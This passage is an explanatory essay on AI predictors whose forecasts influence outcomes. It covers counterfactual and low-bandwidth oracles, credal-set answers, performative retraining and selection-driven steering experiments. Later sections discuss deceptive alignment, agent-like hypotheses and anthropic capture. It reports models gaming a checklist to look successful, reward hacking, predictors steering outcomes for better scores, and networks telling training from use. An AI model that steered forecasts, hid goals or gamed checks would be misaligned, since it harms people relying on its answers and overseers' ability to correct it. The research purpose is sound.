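Suppose a regulator uses an oracle's forecasts of failure to decide which projects to approve and, as a precaution, stops a project whenever its forecast is erased. A stopped project does not fail, so the scorer compares every erased forecast with a failure rate of zero. The oracle learns to answer 0, and the regulator then approves every project for which it receives an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a medical version of this problem, in which asking whether a treatment will work is useful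 only if doctors test the treatment after the answer is erased.

The regulator therefore has to let a random sample of projects go ahead unscreened. Suppose developers submit a thousand AI systems a year, one in twenty would do serious harm, and one forecast in a hundred is erased. The regulator then approves ten systems a year without a forecast, and one of them does serious harm every two years on average. The lottery that Chen and colleagues proposed also lets some harmful systems through, but it requires people to approve a system after reading a forecast that it will do harm. Nobody reads an erased forecast, so people may find the erasure rule easier to follow.

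As with the lottery, making erasures rarer reduces the danger but slows learning. At an erasure rate of one in ten thousand, the oracle would receive a graded answer about once in ten years, and a question about a system's first year of use would take another year to resolve. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes also criticise the method as slow and expensive. Most of a gatekeeper's training would have to come from older data or simulations, with erasures as an occasional check.

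One critic in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objects that the design tries to outwit a powerful optimiser instead of removing the cause of manipulation. The design also needs a scorer that can't be tampered with, and people can't check the erased answers by reading them. The oracle must also aim only to score well on the current question. Otherwise it might use an answer that people do read to help a later copy of itself score well, and shutting it down after each question does not by itself prevent this.

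### When another forecast takes its place

Erasure fails if people get much the same answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to be tempted, because they will still want the answer and can rephrase the question.

Even operators who follow the rule may not be the only ones with an oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each using a counterfactual oracle to forecast semiconductor prices. The same situation can arise with the project. Suppose two firms publish forecasts a and b, and backers who see only one of them react to it in full. When the first firm's system erases a, the backers still read b, so the first oracle learns to answer

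a = 0.2 + 0.4b.

The second oracle likewise learns to answer b = 0.2 + 0.4a. The only solution that fits both oracles is a = b = 1/3. Each oracle ignores its own influence, yet together they reach the public fixed point. If there were several fixed points, they could reach any of them.

Rubi and Johannes consider asking instead about a world where nobody can build an oracle. This would prevent the problem, but they know of no way to train a predictor on such a world, and it might be too different from the real one for the forecasts to be useful. Another option is to ask what would happen if people received a fixed set of probabilities from a much simpler program. This question involves no fixed point, but its answer depends on which program somebody chose.

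Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people already consider safe, instead of hiding its answers. A predictor that can return only a probability is already close to this. It has little room for a persuasive message, but people may still stop a project because of a single number. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against questions where an oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

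### Several correct answers give a predictor a choice

Heitzig's proposal is meant for questions with several self-fulfilling answers. For example, a start-up's chance of success might match a published forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. A predictor could answer 0.9 for companies it favoured and 0.1 for their competitors, and all its forecasts would be accurate. Rubi and Johannes point out that telling the predictor to choose the best answer for humanity would bring back the problem of specifying human values.

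Heitzig proposes reporting a credal set instead of one number. A credal set is a set of probabilities that all remain admissible, such as every value from 0.1 to 0.3. The system can then give people information without choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts.

If a set counts as correct whenever the real chance ends up inside it after publication, somebody still has to choose which set to publish. The range from 0 to 1 always passes that test, and for the start-up, so do the single-value sets {0.1} and {0.9}. Neither of these two contains the other, so there is no smallest acceptable set.

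Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. Let f(C) be the real chance of the event after the system reports the set C, and define

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C}.

F(C) contains every probability that could result from acting on some subset of C, including the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. A set C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. This means that every probability in C could result from acting on some subset of C, and that acting on a subset of C never leads to a probability outside C.

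F is order-preserving: enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because the larger set still has all the parts of the smaller one. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, such a map has a least fixed point, which is a set that satisfies F(C) = C and lies inside every other set that does.

For the proof, let L be the overlap of all the sets C for which F(C) lies inside C. The range from 0 to 1 is one such set. Since L lies inside each C, F(L) lies inside each F(C), and therefore inside each C. So F(L) lies inside L. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), which makes F(L) one of the sets whose overlap is L. So L also lies inside F(L), and therefore F(L) equals L.

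Unlike the argument for single forecasts, this proof does not require people's reactions to be continuous. L is never empty because it contains the chance the event would have if the system gave no answer. If the forecast has no effect on the event, L contains only the ordinary estimate.

### Two answers for one start-up

In Heitzig's worked example, the start-up has a 0.4 chance of success if nobody publishes a forecast. Repeated corrections bring a forecast near 0.1 back to 0.1, and one near 0.9 back to 0.9. They move a forecast near 0.8 away from 0.8, which is therefore the threshold between the two. Heitzig also assumes that a wide forecast range unsettles the founder and pulls the chance of success towards 0.4.

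The least fixed point consists of the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the search starts at 0.4, below the threshold, and moves down. Heitzig proposes a more balanced variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the no-answer value and every self-fulfilling forecast. In the start-up example, this set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

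The formula in the example also gives the chance of success after each answer.

| What the system publishes | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40 | about 0.22 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | about 0.41 |
| 0.90 alone | 0.90 |

Each set contains the company's chance of success once that set is published, so both are correct. But publishing the smaller set almost halves that chance, while publishing the wider one barely changes it.

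### A range for the project

Scattered values are awkward to report, so Heitzig also gives a version that allows only unbroken ranges. Under two conditions, the range runs from the chance of the event without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. First, as the published single forecast rises, the real chance must change continuously and never fall. Second, the reaction to a published range must stay within the span of reactions to the single values in it. The start-up breaks the second condition, because ambiguity pulls its chance towards 0.4.

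The project's reaction function, 0.2 + 0.4p, meets the first condition. Suppose the backers also meet the second, and that the chance of failure is 0.2 if the system gives no answer. Repeatedly correcting the prediction, starting from 0.2, brings it to 1/3, so the system publishes the range from 0.2 to 1/3.

If the backers act on any value or narrower range between 0.2 and 1/3, the real chance of failure will be between 0.28 and 1/3, so the answer is correct. The counterfactual oracle's answer is 0.2, and the only correct public forecast is 1/3. No response to a published answer produces a chance between 0.2 and 0.28, but the range includes those values because it can't have a gap.

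The method even gives an answer for the regulator who stops every project with a published failure probability of 0.3 or more, although no single forecast is correct under that rule. Suppose the regulator applies the rule to the upper end of a published range. The chance of failure is almost 0.32 if the upper end is just below 0.3, and zero if it is 0.3 or more, so the smallest self-consistent range is 0 to 0.32. When the system publishes this range, the regulator stops the project and the chance of failure is 0, which lies within the range. The answer is correct but not very informative, because its lower end only reflects the regulator's power to stop the project.

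### How much agency a fixed rule removes

Heitzig calls the method agency-neutral because the rule determines the answer and leaves the system nothing to select. The method also treats an event and its opposite alike, so swapping success and failure turns every probability p into 1 − p. Both properties are advantages over a predictor that can choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

People still choose the rule, including whether to report the smaller set or the even-handed one, whether to allow scattered values, and what counts as giving no answer. Heitzig acknowledges that the choice between the two sets is a real modelling decision, and for the start-up it changes the chance of success from 0.22 to 0.41. But people make this choice openly, once, for all questions, so the system can't adjust it later to favour a particular company.

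A wide range also leaves its readers with a choice. A founder who hears "between 0.10 and 0.90" learns very little about whether to continue. If an investor needs one number and picks 0.9, and everybody else hears about it, the company will probably succeed. It may be right to leave that choice to people, but a firm that asks thousands of questions will want software to make it, and will then need another rule for choosing. For a gatekeeper, Heitzig suggests comparing the upper end of the range with the safety threshold, and letting the gatekeeper defer a decision as well as approve or refuse.

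The method's main weakness is that it needs to know the reaction function. The system publishes only one set for each question, so nobody observes what would have followed any other set. With probabilities rounded to two decimal places, there are 101 possible values, 5,151 unbroken ranges and more than 10³⁰ possible sets. Conditions like the two for unbroken ranges greatly reduce the work, but someone has to check that real people satisfy them. Heitzig lists how to estimate these untested reactions as an open question.

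An error in the estimates causes an error in the answer. If the predictor estimates that the backers react half as strongly as they really do, the system will publish a range from 0.2 to 0.25, but the real chance of failure will be between 0.28 and 0.30. A predictor with a preference could exploit this without choosing between fixed points. For the start-up, it could falsely estimate that silence leads to a 0.82 chance of success instead of 0.4, so that the search would start above the threshold and climb towards 0.9.

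Heitzig proposes separating the network from the search, much as the Scientist AI design separates the predictor from the scaffold. Training would grade the network on its probability estimates and block learning signals from passing back through the search's choice of set. This should work if the network learns to match outcomes, but a network that searched for a better score could still give false estimates for sets that the system will never publish. Hudson found the same weakness with options that nobody takes.

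### Letting the scaffold prefer the less harmful answer

Bengio and colleagues accept several criteria for the scaffold's choice among self-consistent answers, including results on fixed tests, how closely an answer reproduces itself, and the predicted probability of a specified harm. The start-up's three forecasts all reproduce themselves exactly, so the scaffold can't use the second criterion to choose between them. In cases like this the choice is likely to depend on predicted harm, and Bengio and colleagues expressly permit the scaffold to prefer the answer with the lower predicted harm.

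The difference from Heitzig's rule is clearest in the bank example, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for a run are all self-fulfilling. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.65 if nobody publishes a forecast, corrections lead away from 0.6, and Heitzig's two conditions hold. A scaffold that minimises harm publishes 0.1, and the run probably doesn't happen. Heitzig's interval rule publishes the range from 0.65 to 0.9. This forecast is also correct, but it makes a run more likely than publishing nothing would.

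Most depositors would prefer the harm rule here. It does choose an answer for its effect, but only among answers expected to be accurate, and auditors can read the code that makes the choice. Heitzig's rule doesn't need a definition of harm, so it has no way to screen out harmful answers.

The harm rule relies more heavily on the predictor because it needs correct estimates of which forecasts are self-fulfilling and how much harm would follow each one. A slanted harm estimate could therefore decide which future people get. If depositors don't believe a forecast of 0.1, the newspaper will have published false reassurance during a run. The definition of harm can also leave something out. A forecast that prevents a run on an unsound bank may let it keep taking deposits for another year.

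## Does learning from the results of its own predictions teach a predictor to steer?

A predictor in regular use builds up a record of what it published and what happened afterwards, and developers will want to train on it. The effect depends on the training method. In the example of the project that needs outside backers, where the chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.4p once a forecast of p is public, three ways of learning lead to three different forecasts.

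Developers could train the predictor once, on an archive of projects that nobody forecast in public. Of those projects, 20 per cent failed, so the predictor predicts a 20 per cent chance of failure. After it publishes that forecast, 28 per cent of projects fail, but it never learns this, so it can neither correct for its influence nor exploit it.

Developers could instead publish forecasts for a batch of projects, retrain the predictor on the results, and repeat. The forecasts then move step by step to 1/3, the correct public forecast. Or developers could train the predictor to improve its average score, including any improvement that comes from its effect on the backers, which leads to a forecast of 0. Only this last procedure produces steering, and much of the disagreement is about how easily developers could use it by accident.

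### When retraining settles down

The forecast of 1/3 is performatively stable, and the forecast of 0 is performatively optimal. Both terms come from a 2020 paper by Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, which showed that repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable model under three conditions. The loss function must be smooth, meaning its slope never changes faster than some rate β, and strongly convex, meaning its slope always changes at least as fast as some rate γ. The data must also not react too strongly to the model. If changing the model shifts the data by at most ε times as much, ε must be below γ/β. For the quadratic score on a single probability, β and γ are equal, so it is enough for the slope of the reaction function to stay between −1 and 1. The project's slope is 0.4, so each retraining cuts the forecast's distance from 1/3 by 60 per cent.

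The same paper gives an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. For the project, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 1/3, so the two models are not close.

When people react more strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose a company repairs its AI systems when a predictor warns of harm. The chance of harm is 0.9 if the published risk is 0, and each 0.1 of published risk prompts repairs that lower the real risk by 0.15, until none is left. A forecast of 0.36 would be correct, but a predictor that starts at 0 and is retrained to match the latest result each time never reaches it. Its forecasts alternate between 0.9, which is too high because the repairs it prompts remove all the risk, and 0, which is too low because it prompts no repairs. If each update instead moves the forecast only a quarter of the way towards the latest result, it settles at 0.36.

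Developers can also skip most of the retraining rounds. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that they can work out how strongly people react from three successive models, provided the reaction is linear and stays the same. If retraining on the project starts from 0, the first three forecasts are 0, 0.2 and 0.28. The second change, 0.08, is 0.4 times the first, so the slope of the reaction is 0.4 and the stable forecast is 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 1/3. The calculation fails if the backers' trust in the predictor changes between rounds, because the ratio then mixes their reaction with the change in trust.

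Hardt's main result is that retraining can cope even when predictions influence outcomes very strongly, if developers penalise large predictions. The model then converges on the direction of whatever part of the outcome it does not influence. If a video's position on the page accounts for 90 per cent of clicks and its quality for 10 per cent, repeated retraining still settles on quality. That helps a service that only has to rank videos, but a gatekeeper needs the probability itself, which the penalty distorts. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining on the project settles at 0.125 when the real chance of failure is 0.25, and developers have to correct for this afterwards.

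### Cut-offs, and what calibration leaves out

A regulator's cut-off violates the condition on people's reactions. If the regulator stops every project with a published failure probability of 0.3 or more, no single forecast is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Their result covers any learning method with "no regret", meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. A random choice among the models such a method produces as it learns is stable, however people react.

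Suppose the regulator's predictor makes a tiny correction after each project. When its forecast is just below 0.3, the project goes ahead and fails 32 per cent of the time, so the average correction is slightly upwards. When the forecast reaches 0.3, the regulator stops the project, nothing fails, and the downward correction is 15 times as large. The forecast therefore hovers at the cut-off, spending about 15 rounds out of 16 just below it. Overall, 30 per cent of the projects fail, as forecast. But the regulator stops one project in sixteen only because of timing, and a check that separated the projects that went ahead from the stopped ones would find failure rates of 32 per cent and zero.

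In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) responds to Morgenstern's doubts about public forecasting. Perdomo shows that developers can efficiently find a randomised predictor whose forecasts match what happens, both overall and within each group on a chosen list, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in how people react. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

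Perdomo also proved that such a predictor can have the worst possible score. Suppose an event's real chance always equals the published forecast. A predictor that always publishes 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated, but its average quadratic penalty is 0.25, the highest possible in this case. Publishing 0 or 1 would bring no penalty. Perdomo sees this missed improvement as a weakness of aiming for calibration. It is partly reassuring for people worried about steering, because a learning procedure that only matches outcomes has no tendency to move toward the forecasts that score better. But it also has no tendency to avoid bad outcomes, so it could settle on a forecast that gives a bank run a 50% chance of happening.

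### Where the credit stops

Whether training ends at a stable or an optimal forecast depends on whether the predictor gets credit for its effects. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) analyses training in which a stop-gradient blocks that credit. It models the predictor as a game between two parts. One part chooses a forecast, p, and scores best when p matches the other part's belief, q. The other part scores best when q matches the real chance after p is announced, f(p). At an equilibrium, neither part can improve its score by changing alone. This requires p = q and q = f(p), so every equilibrium is a fixed point. In the project example, the fixed point is 1/3. If the part that chooses the forecast moves first and anticipates how the belief will respond, the game ends at 0 instead.

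Ordinary training on observed outcomes already includes the block, but several common methods remove it, as Treutlein and colleagues point out. Policy gradients, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, try different answers and strengthen those that scored better. Q-learning estimates the average score that follows each answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate, so on the project it would choose 0. An automated search for good training settings can have the same effect if it compares settings by the losses that accumulate while the predictor is in use. An engineer who switched methods for speed or convenience could turn an accurate predictor into one that steers, without changing the score or the data.

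The incentive to steer is weaker if many predictors share the influence. Suppose the backers react to the average of ten forecasts, and each of the ten predictors seeks its own best score. In equilibrium, they all publish about 0.321 and the real chance of failure is about 0.329, whereas a single score-seeking predictor would publish 0. If developers instead trained the ten together on their total score, the incentive would return in full.

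The mathematics shows what training rewards, but not how a trained network arrives at its answers. A network trained with the block in place could reach 1/3 by averaging similar cases, by simulating the backers, or by searching through possible answers for one that will come true. All three would look the same during training. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a predictor which searches for fixed points may still influence outcomes in harmful ways, and that on new questions it may aim for something other than the training objective. Experiments are needed to find out what predictors learn from this training.

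### Selection brought out what gradient descent did not

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) reported the classic experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built test problems so simple that almost any learner with an incentive to steer should succeed in steering.

In one problem, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner's guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be zero on the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but makes the other number trivial to predict next round. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never took advantage of this.

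Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The score stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often ended up guessing above 0.5.

The other test problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point immediately but loses a full point on the next round. The experimenters set the learners to maximize only the immediate reward, so they should always have defected. Ordinarily trained learners did, but learners that had undergone selection often cooperated.

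Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested each separately. Selection can reward results over a longer period than the learner's own objective covers. Selection can also be misled by a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is receiving the benefit of that cooperation when the algorithm checks its score. The correlation alone was enough to produce cooperation. In three of five runs, learners that used Q-learning, with no selection and no weight on future rewards, still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

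Even when each answer was graded separately, these learners accepted a loss on one question to make a later one easier, so the economist in the Predict-O-Matic story was too optimistic.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up points to make the next round easier then helps another learner that it competes with in selection. In both test problems, context swapping reduced steering to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

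Context swapping failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service. There, seeing an article at the top of the page made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. With selection, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Below that level, selection led to less change than ordinary training. If the pattern holds elsewhere, tests on weak predictors could give false reassurance about strong ones.

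These learners were too simple to show much agency. In the guessing problem, the learner is just two adjustable numbers. It takes no inputs and cannot foresee anything. Guesses above 0.5 spread through the population because of their effect on the next round, so the steering came from the selection process rather than the learner. The experiments are strong evidence that selection can reward steering when nobody intends it. They do not show whether such a reward would teach a predictor that can model its own effects a general habit of steering.

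### Language models that learn from their own output

Research on language models has since looked mainly at drift under *recursive training*, in which each new model is trained partly on text from the last one. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that the results depend on the human text used at the start. Drift was more harmful when that text had a more varied vocabulary, and less harmful when it was of higher quality or had a wider range of meanings. Political bias could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on which way the human text leaned. Drift that changes direction with the starting text looks more like a product of that text than an aim the models share, although the study was not designed to detect aims.

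In theory, a modest supply of outside data can stop the drift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an earlier proof that retraining stabilizes if generated text makes up a small enough part of the training data. In Hardt's newer analysis, much less fresh text is enough. If a tenth of each generation's data is new human writing and the previous model wrote the rest, the distance from human writing shrinks by a tenth with each generation, and less than a tenth of it is left after 22 generations. This assumes unlimited data and an unchanging source of human writing. But a predictor that people consult changes the supposedly fresh data, because people write about its answers and act on them.

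One such loop has already affected a widely used product. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. Reinforcement learning taught the models to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their output to train new models, which picked up the habit. The habit spread through undirected drift, and nothing suggests that a model mentioned goblins in order to influence its successors.

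Experiments with feedback inside a single conversation come closer to steering. *Honesty to Subterfuge* gave four of OpenAI's 2024 models repeated chances to reflect on their own attempts at a task. All four could end up gaming the task, for example by editing a checklist to make their work look more successful, without being trained on a series of tasks that invite cheating. Freezing a predictor's weights may therefore not stop it from learning, because it can still adapt to the scoring if it sees how its earlier answers scored. The Scientist AI design would prevent this by keeping no memory between questions. But the experiments tested chat models carrying out tasks, and gaming a checklist is different from choosing a forecast for its effect on the public.

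The most important gap in the evidence is that none of this work subjects a forecasting language model to the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues used.

### Hospitals, schools, police and recommendations

Outside the laboratory, predictions often change the data that developers later collect. Most known cases need no steering to explain them.

Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than those without it. The data were accurate, but the patients with asthma had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. Giving them less care because of the rating would have endangered them. The model had learned from a fixed archive shaped by doctors' past decisions, so its own answers played no part in the error. Avoiding feedback during training therefore does not protect a predictor from this mistake. To avoid it, the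 predictor has to estimate what would happen under a different treatment.

In Wisconsin schools, predictions about graduation were meant to change the outcome. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that the graduation rate jumps at that point, with students below the cut-off doing better than those above it. The schools intended this effect, and it is not steering by the model. It could still cause harmful drift if developers retrained the model without recording who had received help. The new model would learn to predict that such students were not at risk, and the schools might withdraw the help.

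Acting on a crime forecast can change the data used to judge it. Patrols sent to a district may deter crime there, which makes the forecast look too high. They may also record offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, which makes it look right. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, only patrols record offences, and every patrol goes to the district with more offences on record. A district that starts with one extra recorded offence will then stay ahead permanently, and each new batch of data will seem to confirm the forecast. A simple average of past records would produce the same result, so this is drift rather than steering.

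Steering is more plausible in recommender systems. Companies commonly compare versions of a recommender by what users do after seeing its suggestions, and keep the version that did best. A version can do well by changing users' tastes as well as by predicting them, as in the simulated news service. Even so, a change in users' tastes doesn't prove steering, because showing people more of what they clicked on last time could change their tastes without any such selection.

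### Learning from failures under LawZero's rule

LawZero's rule of consequence-invariant training still allows a predictor to learn from experience. Bengio and colleagues let developers add the results of released answers to the dataset for a later training run, so the new dataset will contain the effects of the old predictor. This does little harm if the dataset also records what the old predictor published. For example, if the records show that 28 per cent of projects failed after a published forecast of 0.2, the new predictor can attribute the extra failures to the forecast's publication. If nobody recorded the forecasts, the projects seem to have become riskier, and the forecasts of successive predictors drift towards 1/3.

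The drift would be more serious for Heitzig's start-up. With incomplete records, the first predictor would publish 0.4, the chance of success without a forecast, and later predictors would publish lower and lower forecasts until they reached the self-fulfilling one, 0.1. Even if every predictor followed LawZero's rule, nine in ten of these companies would still fail. The rule therefore prevents training from rewarding steering, but preventing drift requires complete records of past answers.

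Retiring predictors that performed badly is harder to reconcile with the rule, because it selects predictors by the consequences of their forecasts. In practice, customers will abandon a predictor with a poor record. Suppose many firms offer slightly different predictors, and each year the firms with the worst scores on live forecasts go out of business. A lower published forecast for the project always earns a better average score, so competition would gradually push the surviving predictors' forecasts towards 0.

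That pressure is weak on a single type of question. The average penalty differs by only 0.022 between publishing 0 and publishing 1/3, and individual results vary a great deal. Each predictor would need to forecast about 1,500 projects before the difference was twice its standard error. Telling 0.30 apart from 1/3 would take about 13,000 projects each. A popular predictor could easily make that many forecasts.

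There is also a limit to how much this kind of selection can teach. Keeping the best of twenty predictors every year for ten years supplies about 43 bits of information, far less than one ordinary training run. That is too little to build an elaborate plan from nothing, but more than enough to produce a simple bias, such as a tendency to give low estimates. Selection could also favour a predictor that already had a plan for some other reason.

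Developers can reduce the pressure by changing how they compare predictors. They can show every candidate the same past projects, along with the forecast people saw, and ask how likely failure was given that forecast. For projects with a published forecast of 0.2, the best answer is 0.28. All the candidates are scored on the same outcomes, so none gets credit for making a project easier to predict. This seems to fit LawZero's rule, because the records are fixed before the new training run begins.

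The rule will be hardest to follow after a disaster. If a gatekeeper correctly estimates a one-in-a-thousand risk of serious harm for each of a thousand AI systems, we would expect about one of them to cause serious harm. The public will probably then demand a new gatekeeper, even though the estimates were right. Replacing it would be selection by consequences, which would favour predictors that exaggerate every risk. To follow the rule, a regulator would have to decide in advance what counts as a bad forecast, and keep a predictor whose forecasts were good even after a disaster.

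### An experiment that could tell bias from steering

Researchers could test much of this with a language model that reads a project description and returns a probability. They would train one copy to match outcomes and put another through many generations of selection based on its live scores, using only projects whose backers withdraw when the forecast is bad. On the standard project, the theory predicts that the first copy will forecast about 1/3 and the second close to 0.

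A model that forecasts close to 0 may have learned to steer, or it may only have learned to give low numbers. To find out which, the researchers could test both copies on an unfamiliar kind of project, in which a high forecast of failure leads engineers to fix faults. If the forecast is p, the chance of failure is 0.4 − 0.4p. The correct public forecast is then about 0.286, but the forecast with the best average score is 1/3, because the extra repairs make the project more likely to succeed and so easier to predict. A model that had only learned to give low numbers would answer below 0.286, while one that had learned to steer would answer above it, even though training had only rewarded lower forecasts.

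The researchers could then repeat the selection with the fairer comparison, in which every candidate gets the same past projects and published forecasts. If steering appeared under live scoring but not under the fairer comparison, that would support LawZero's view that the danger comes from rewarding consequences. If the copy trained only to match outcomes also answered 1/3 on the unfamiliar project, removing that reward would not be enough to prevent steering.

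## Could a predictor acquire goals that nothing in its training rewards?

If developers train a predictor on a fixed archive and fully follow LawZero's rule of consequence-invariant training, the training doesn't favour steering, but it doesn't rule it out. Many different networks can give the same answers on the archive and different answers afterwards. One might always estimate honestly, while another does so only as long as honesty serves some other goal.

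Researchers have proposed three ways a predictor could acquire goals that its training does not reward. An inner optimiser, meaning a process that pursues a goal the training objective did not specify, could form inside the network. One of the hypotheses the predictor uses to explain its data could itself be an agent with aims. Or the predictor could copy goals from the people whose writing it learns from.

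### An agent that predicts well for its own ends

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compared the kinds of system that training on prediction might produce. They worried most about an agent that has a goal unrelated to prediction, such as making more paperclips, and understands that it is in training. Training would change the agent if it predicted badly, so it predicts as well as it can and waits for a chance to pursue its goal. This is called deceptive alignment, and on the archive such an agent looks exactly like an honest predictor.

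They describe two ways a predictor might acquire such goals. A network could pick up rough goals early in training and later understand the training process well enough to protect those goals by hiding them. Alternatively, training might favour compact networks. An agent with a very simple long-term goal can work out that it should predict well, so its weights don't need to contain the developers' objective.

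Both stories require a training objective that is hard to learn, as "satisfy human preferences" would be. Accurate prediction is much simpler, because once a network has a good model of the world, an instruction to report what that model predicts takes very little extra description. Suppose, for illustration, that every extra bit of description halves the chance that training finds a network, and that a paperclip goal takes 20 bits. If the developers' objective took 1,000 bits, the paperclip agent would have an overwhelming advantage. If it took 25 bits, the advantage would be only 32 to 1, and a small difference elsewhere in the network could reverse it. Getting a network to adopt the objective its developers trained it on is called inner alignment, and Hubinger and colleagues call prediction "the easiest inner alignment problem that we are aware of".

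A predictor also needs a rule for how its data arise from the world, and the rule has to cover cases unlike those in its training data. An honest predictor must store that rule. A deceptive agent could work out whichever version suits it when needed, which might make it the simpler network, but it would need its own rule for judging how well it was achieving its goal. Hubinger and colleagues think which network is simpler depends mainly on which of these rules is simpler, so they suggest collecting data in as straightforward a way as possible.

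They also expect a network trained only to predict to remain unaware of its own situation for longer, since that awareness helps little with most predictions. Training that grades each answer separately does not directly reward planning ahead. But people plan ahead, so a network that predicts people well must contain mechanisms for long-term planning, and training might repurpose them.

### Why a schemer and not a crash?

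The argument so far doesn't explain why training would produce a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their results. Countless other systems fit the archive as well as the scheming agent does. For example, a network could predict perfectly on the archive and answer 0.5 to every question afterwards, or crash as soon as training ends.

The way networks learn strengthens the objection. Training improves a network in small steps, so a network that schemed flawlessly would have to develop from one that schemed with mistakes. The earlier network would sometimes mistake training for real use and distort an answer, making it less accurate. Training would then weaken whatever part of the network had caused the distortion, because dropping the scheme is a simpler correction than learning to scheme without mistakes.

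Those who expect predictors to become consequentialists reply that a capable predictor already makes many internal choices, such as which inputs to attend to and when to stop reasoning. Training shapes these choices to improve accuracy. If the predictor later finds new ways to improve its accuracy, including influencing people, it may use them too. The crashing network, by contrast, needs an honest predictor plus a trigger that training doesn't favor, because the trigger does nothing useful during training.

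This reply gives the consequentialist an advantage over the crashing network, but not over a plain honest predictor, which needs neither a trigger nor a goal. Deciding how to spend computation on a question is also different from choosing the answer for its effects. The sceptic therefore has the stronger argument about what to expect by default, but that argument doesn't make the chance of a schemer negligible. The part about clumsy predecessors also depends on how hard it is for a network to recognise training.

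Telling training from use may not be very hard for a predictor. In *Language models recognize dropout and gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers at LawZero disturbed language models' internal activity while the models read one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. From a few examples, they could also learn to distinguish dropout, which developers have used during training, from random noise, which developers sometimes add during use. A network might therefore recognise training from its own internal activity, whatever question it received. Developers can remove this cue by not using dropout, but there may be others.

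### Hypotheses that are themselves agents

Vanessa Kosoy, whose two-outcome model showed how a predictor can drift, argued in the same discussion that some of the hypotheses a Bayesian predictor weighs may be intelligent agents with aims of their own. Such an agent could predict accurately to gain weight, then make one prediction designed to have irreversible effects. The agent would lose weight if that prediction was wrong, though perhaps too late to matter, and would gain even more if it was self-fulfilling.

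Accuracy alone doesn't let the agent overtake an honest hypothesis. Suppose the honest hypothesis starts with 999 times the agent's weight and both make identical predictions on the archive. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 999 to 1. The agent gains only on hypotheses that predict worse than it does.

The harm it could do with that weight depends on how the predictor turns weights into answers. If the predictor reports a weighted average, as the Scientist AI's target does, the agent can move any answer by at most a thousandth. In Kosoy's model, the predictor instead picks one hypothesis at random for each answer, with probability equal to its weight. Over 1,000 questions, the agent then has about a 63 per cent chance of supplying at least one answer.

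An average would be dangerous only if the agent-like hypothesis started with a large weight. Kosoy, drawing on an earlier argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, suggested that this could happen if a powerful predictor considered the possibility that all its data come from a simulation run by somebody else. If that hypothesis has a short description, it will get a lot of weight under a prior based on simplicity, and whoever runs the simulation could decide what the predictor predicts. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem anthropic capture. They think developers will probably have to change training so that the predictor considers only physical sources for its data, and that wording questions carefully can't solve the problem.

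Bengio and colleagues reply that if a malicious agent were the best explanation of the data, the predictor's explanations would reveal it. The predictor would also predict harm from that agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply is convincing for a malicious agent inside the world the predictor describes, such as a fraudster or a hostile AI system. It is less convincing for a simulator, who could ensure that exactly those actions that would do harm in the real world have harmless results in the simulation. The posterior would then underestimate the danger, and so would a predictor that matched it perfectly.

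### Goals copied from people

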